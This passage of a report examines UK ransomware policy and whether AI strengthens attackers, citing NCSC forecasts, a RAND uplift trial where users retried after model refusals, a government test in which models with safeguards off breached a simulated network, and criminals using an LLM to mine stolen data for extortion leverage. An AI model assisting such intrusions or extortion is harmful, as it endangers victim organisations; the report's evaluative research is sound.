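| Signalling value | High: affiliates learned that police had their details | Medium: the warning reached other criminals, and some became harder to trace |

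The grade for longevity depends most on when someone awards it. "High" would have been reasonable in February 2025, when no recent attacks had been reported in the UK, but not after June 2026. "Low" would be too harsh, because LockBit lost its dominance for at least a year, which probably spared some organisations an attack.

The market grades are less certain, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the operation. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues see the lists of victims on leak sites as a unique opportunity to evaluate police work, and used them to assess five types of intervention, but these lists leave out many of the victims who pay.

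### Criminals whom police cannot arrest

Police disrupt ransomware groups largely as a substitute for arresting their members. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and its government tolerates ransomware groups that attack other countries. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation, analysed 300 ransomware actors and found that 54% of those it could attribute had links to Russia, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #258 Nowhere to Hide Accountability to Fight Global Ransomware*. Western police can name people like Khoroshev, freeze their money and make foreign travel dangerous for them, but cannot arrest them in Russia.

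Some criminals may have closer ties to the Russian state. Investigators connected LockBitSupp with Maksim Yakubets of Evil Corp, another Russian cybercrime group. According to Computer Weekly, Yakubets's father-in-law, a former intelligence officer, probably gave him access to senior Kremlin officials, and Russian spy agencies may have given Yakubets tasks. These personal connections do not show that the Russian state directed LockBit. The state's protection also has limits. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) includes a timeline of Russian police action on cybercrime in its study of the relationship between the state and cybercriminals.

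British police also face a newer problem at home with Scattered Spider. Its young, English-speaking members live in countries where police can arrest them, but each case requires searches, interviews and large volumes of digital evidence, often from abroad. Many suspects are first-time offenders who care more about status than money, and investigators still rely on the Computer Misuse Act of 1990. In *Jamie MacColl responds to the charging of two suspects*, MacColl questioned whether the police and the Crown Prosecution Service could sustain such cases alongside their work on Russian groups.

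MacColl and Lyne think the police have broadly the right approach but too few people and too little money to pursue both threats. They do not expect significant new funding, so they call for hard choices about priorities. They suggest that the government use its revised National Cyber Strategy to reconsider the direction, and its planned police reforms to consider reorganising forces. They do not say which work the police should drop. Russian-speaking groups carry out more attacks, but Scattered Spider's attacks often attract more attention, which could push ministers towards the smaller problem.

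### Cooperation, and attacks on poorer countries

A country that shelters criminals can undo much of what others achieve, so governments have tried to act together. The United States brought just over 30 members into the Counter Ransomware Initiative in 2021, according to *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (Teo, 2025). In October 2025 the initiative's 74 members promised in *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2025) to deny ransomware criminals safe haven and to support members under attack. The promise does not bind Russia, which is not a member.

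MacColl spoke about partnerships between governments and companies at the initiative's 2024 summit in Washington, where RUSI formally joined the initiative's advisory panel for business and civil society. At the same summit, the UK, other countries and several insurance bodies endorsed guidance for victims who are deciding whether to pay. RUSI says the guidance came from a recommendation in its research. MacColl called the initiative "a unique forum" for countries, industry and civil society to work out responses to ransomware.

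The Counter Ransomware Initiative's momentum is now in doubt. Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso (2026) report in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* that it had grown to 76 countries and organisations by the time it met in Singapore on 16 October 2026, but that for the first time the members published no joint statement.

Wider membership matters because pressure in rich countries may move attacks to poorer ones. Joseph Jarnecki and MacColl argued this in August 2022, in RUSI's *Ransomware Now Threatens the Global South*. That spring, the Conti and Hive groups had paralysed Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and its president had declared a national emergency. Jarnecki and MacColl thought the FBI's seizure of ransom money, American sanctions and a stronger response to attacks on infrastructure had made large Western targets riskier to attack. Poorer countries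 were putting services online faster than they could secure them, and were less able to retaliate.

They presented this as one likely cause among several. Rapid digitisation could have produced more victims in these countries even if Western police had done nothing, and a few prominent attacks aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. LockBit's recent behaviour doesn't fit the pattern well. In the first week of September 2026, IntelFusions counted nine new claims by the group: four in the Netherlands, three in the United States, and one each in Germany and Japan. One week of one group's claims is weak evidence, but LockBit was clearly still targeting rich countries.

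The recommendations make sense even if the displacement is small. Jarnecki and MacColl wanted Britain to help countries that other donors neglect, and the NCSC to work with more small states. They also wanted diplomats to raise Russia's sheltering of criminals with India, Brazil and South Africa, because Moscow was courting those governments and might listen to them.

### Four paths to 2029

In December 2026 the same four researchers published a sixth Pharos report, *Future Trajectories of Ransomware and Government Countermeasures* (Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, 2026), about how governments and criminals may respond to each other from 2026 to 2029. The report identifies four trajectories. Recent events offer some support for each, at least if the trajectories' names are taken literally.

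Under "persistent disruption equilibrium", police would keep breaking up groups and criminals would keep regrouping, without either side winning. LockBit's history since 2024 fits this best. Under "strategic escalation and politicisation", ransomware would become more of a contest between states. The alleged links between Russian criminals and intelligence agencies and American interest in offensive cyber operations are both signs of a move in that direction.

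"Regulatory and financial containment" would mean reducing the criminals' income through rules and financial pressure. British attempts include the payment ban and the February 2025 sanctions on Zservers, a Russian hosting company that allegedly supported LockBit attacks. This approach depends on other countries taking similar steps, because British victims provide only a small part of the criminals' income.

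In the remaining trajectory, "criminal substitution and displacement", offenders would change their methods or their victims. Linares had already seen some groups stop encrypting files and rely on extortion over stolen data, because defenders often caught them when they deployed the ransomware. Others could shift to victims in countries with weaker defences, or find new ways to make money from stolen data with the help of AI. Police could then report fewer ransomware attacks while the same people kept committing other crimes.

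## Does AI make attackers more dangerous? MacColl's argument and the official forecasts

Will Lyne and MacColl expect AI to speed up parts of a ransomware group's work without changing the business itself in the short to medium term. In RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, published on 27 August 2026, they rejected a prediction security companies often make, that AI will let novices carry out serious attacks and let ransomware run without human help, on a scale that defenders cannot match. They take most seriously AI's effect on what criminals can do with data they have already stolen.

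The NCSC has published forecasts on the same subject since January 2024, and it puts more weight than Lyne and MacColl do on AI that helps attackers get into networks. Lyne and MacColl do not mention those forecasts, and the NCSC published its latest ones after their commentary, so neither side is responding to the other.

### Business models before technology

Lyne and MacColl argue that the ransomware of the late 2010s shared many elements with banking malware that had existed for nearly a decade, but the business around it was new. Criminals turned from individuals to organisations, which could afford larger ransoms. They ran attacks by hand and tailored the ransom demand to each victim. They specialised, sometimes organised themselves like companies, and built brands that victims would recognise in a negotiation. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect the money.

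Cryptocurrency fits this account less well than the other changes because it was a new technology. Criminals did not invent it, but it solved their problem of getting paid. A technology from outside the criminal world can therefore transform ransomware if it removes an obstacle that holds criminals back, and AI might do the same.

Lyne and MacColl also argue that criminals seldom innovate while their old methods still make money. So many organisations have weak defences that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited, and a group whose phishing emails work will keep sending them. The spread of double extortion fits this argument, because it let criminals get round victims' backups.

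At one point, however, they acknowledge that criminals will also innovate when it increases profit. If criminals innovate only when profits fall, they will make little use of AI while ransomware pays well. But if the prospect of higher profits is enough, they will adopt AI once it is cheap and reliable, even if profits are already high. Not every criminal has to be inventive, because ransomware-as-a-service lets affiliates use tools they would never have built themselves.

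Lyne and MacColl's most important claim is that criminals are not short of access to networks now. They are responding to some specialists' fear that models such as Anthropic's Mythos will find so many software flaws that criminals will break into far more networks. Their example is the Cl0p group, which exploited a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit and took data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. The group showed signs of struggling to handle so many.

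If Cl0p lacked the people to deal with its victims, AI that read the files and wrote to the victims might have let it profit from more of them. Coker (2026) reports in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* that some groups already use chatbots for the first stage of a negotiation. Criminals also have plentiful access overall and can easily find some badly protected company, but they may not find a way into a particular bank or power station. AI that finds flaws could change which organisations they reach, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

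Bob McArdle, who leads cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, expects a larger change. He told a Dublin conference on 11 November 2026 that ransomware had been "pretty stagnant and boring" and that AI had so far only made it faster. He thinks that in 2027 AI will make access so easy to gain that brokers will struggle to sell it and will instead offer ransomware groups deeper control of a victim's network. He also expects more groups to form and the largest to take over smaller ones. McArdle's employer sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution. If the price of access does fall but the number of victims barely changes, Lyne and MacColl will have been right that access was not the constraint.

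They are also sceptical about reports of ransomware run by AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. They point out that in the JADEPUFFER case, a human still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attacks at every stage. Most criminal use of AI that researchers have observed is more mundane. Leaked chats from the Black Basta group show members discussing ChatGPT for writing phishing messages, fixing faulty software and checking stolen email addresses.

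JADEPUFFER was not fully automated, but that is little reassurance. If an agent lets one person do the work of five, a small group can attack more victims even with a human supervising the agent. Lyne and MacColl accept that AI could loosen the organisational limits on ransomware groups, but see little evidence that groups are successfully using it this way yet.

### Making more money from stolen data

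Ransomware groups often copy entire databases and then cannot make sense of them, because they lack the staff, the expertise and sometimes the English to find the few valuable documents. AI could do much of the reading for them, and Lyne and MacColl describe two ways for criminals to profit from this.

One use of AI is to put more pressure on the victim. FulcrumSec, a group that mainly steals data and threatens to publish it, used a large language model to search a victim's files for leverage and used the results in the negotiation. Lyne and MacColl take this case from a report by the security company GuidePoint. They think specialists could sell the method to other groups as a service if it makes victims pay more, or more often.

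The other is to sell the data. In March 2026 criminals launched Leak Bazaar, a dark-web marketplace for data from ransomware attacks. Sellers could have years of material to offer, since groups have little reason to delete what they steal. Police found that LockBit had kept data even from victims who paid.

MacColl's 2024 study of victims found no sign of systematic fraud with stolen personal data. That could change if AI cuts the time needed to sort the data from weeks to hours. People whose records criminals took years ago could then become victims again.

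The evidence so far comes from one group and one marketplace, and Lyne and MacColl say that few criminals appear to have adopted either method. A group known to sell the data of victims who paid also gives the next victim less reason to pay, so resale makes most sense for data from victims who refused. McArdle nevertheless takes a similar view and, according to Coker, expects the sale of stolen data to grow alongside extortion during 2027.

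### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC made its first detailed forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years by improving existing methods. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI during that time. The NCSC also estimated the uplift, the extra capability an attacker gains from using AI, for three types of attacker. On its scale, "moderate uplift" is less than "uplift".

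| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Building malicious tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
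| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC estimated that less-skilled attackers had the most to gain from AI in deceiving people, but nothing to gain in moving through a network once inside. A ransomware attack needs both, so these estimates did not imply that AI would turn novices into ransomware operators. Unlike Lyne and MacColl, the NCSC still thought that easier access would probably add to the global ransomware threat. It agreed with them, more than two years earlier, that attackers would analyse stolen data faster and do more damage with it.

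The NCA reasoned about money much as Lyne and MacColl do. The NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* reported the NCA's view that no other cybercrime was likely to replace ransomware in 2024, because ransomware was profitable and had an established business model.

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC again expected AI to improve existing methods. It judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely in that period because skilled attackers would still have to take part. But it now thought the most significant development would probably be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten that further. It also expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools to less-skilled ones.

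In its next and more specific forecast, in November 2026, the NCSC called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC ranks "highly likely" between "likely" and "almost certain". Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He said this was because attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses at great scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

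Lyne and MacColl could accept most of this, since they also expect AI to make familiar attacks more efficient. The NCSC's figures show that such attacks still work well. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks used known flaws, stolen passwords or deception.

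The forecast for 2028 could also come true without contradicting Lyne and MacColl, because one attack on one hospital would fulfil it and they doubt only that AI-run ransomware will become widespread. The criminals might also have managed that attack without AI. Their view does conflict with Horne's warning, which assumes that more exploitable weaknesses will lead to more incidents. If ransomware groups already have more access than they can use, more weaknesses will not necessarily lead to more ransomware attacks, though they may lead to more spying or sabotage.

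### Tests of people and of models

The best evidence on less-skilled attackers comes from a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave hacking challenges to 157 people of differing skill between September 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned half the participants to use AI tools and half to work without them. The challenges included three complete attacks.

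Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times faster for the technical group. Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, so chance could account for them. AI helped most on the opening questions, which suggests that it gave novices some basic skills, or the confidence to continue, more than it helped them through every task.

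These results support Lyne and MacColl's doubts about an army of novice hackers, but they do not show that AI made no difference. The 157 people were split by skill and by access to AI, so the groups were small and even a useful gain could look like chance. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of them needed three or more further attempts. Criminals using models without safeguards might gain more.

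The trial's larger limitation is its age. Aguirre and colleagues tested 2025 models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models can do much more without a person. The NCSC pointed this out on 1 December 2026 in a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

The post followed a test by the AI Security Institute on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had designed with the NCSC. The institute had not planted a way in, but KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier the same year, never did.

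The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The network was smaller than most real ones, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than the testers intended. The NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, and it expected models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027.

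Zero Energy tested whole attacks, so its results bear on the work inside the network that now takes up criminals' time, as well as on access. An attempt that costs a few hundred dollars is also a small risk beside a ransom of hundreds of thousands, which weakens Lyne and MacColl's argument that criminals gain little from spending time and taking risks on new methods. Criminals would still need people and organisation to deal with the victim, collect the money and avoid the police.

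### What attackers are doing

Reports of real attacks at first supported the sceptics. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. According to the same article, Dave Chismon of the NCSC expected such a rise because an attacker's software can detect at once whether a break-in worked, so it can learn by trial and error. A defender's software often has no such signal, and a mistake can shut down the system it is protecting.

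Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors reported intruders using AI agents built for security testing, often with cheap models that anyone can download. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without them, but exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect.

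This is the best evidence so far that attackers will adopt AI quickly, but it does not yet show that AI has increased ransomware. The NCSC was describing attacks of all kinds, and some intruders may have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. A rise in successful ransomware attacks, or in the money they bring in, would be stronger evidence against Lyne and MacColl's argument.

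In another RUSI commentary, *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, George Balston wrote that criminals were adopting AI rapidly. He cited a more awkward example, a Google report from May 2026 about criminals preparing to attack many organisations through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that AI had helped them develop a way to exploit it. Criminals who already had all the access they could use would have had little reason to do this, so at least some seem to want more, or better, access than they have.

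### Are profits falling?

Lyne and MacColl think criminals are unlikely to adopt AI agents widely unless existing methods become much less profitable. In December 2025 they noted that payment rates were falling, which by their reasoning should lead to more innovation. But in August 2026 they still judged the established ways of running ransomware to be more profitable than the new ones.

Both statements can be true, because profit depends on more than the payment rate. In an invented example, a group attacks 100 organisations and 40 of them pay £100,000 each, which brings in £4 million. If the share that pays falls to 25%, the group earns £2.5 million. Attacking 160 organisations would bring its income back to £4 million, which is worthwhile if the extra 60 attacks do not cost too much. Falling payment rates could therefore make AI attractive even to a group whose income is steady, because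 it needs to attack more victims with the same staff.

Leak Bazaar opened after payment rates had begun to fall, which also fits the theory. But AI was becoming cheaper and more capable over the same period, which could explain the new interest in stolen data equally well. Knowing which groups adopt AI first would help to distinguish the two explanations. The groups that have lost the most income should lead if lost income is the cause, while successful groups should adopt AI just as early if the cause is cheaper AI.

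Payment bans, better backups and police operations are all meant to make ransomware less profitable, and Lyne and MacColl expect criminals to innovate when profits fall. Governments still have reason to reduce those profits, but the theory suggests that criminals will look for other ways to make money. Under the British ban, a group that cannot ransom stolen hospital records will have more reason to sell them, and AI will make it easier to find the records worth buying.
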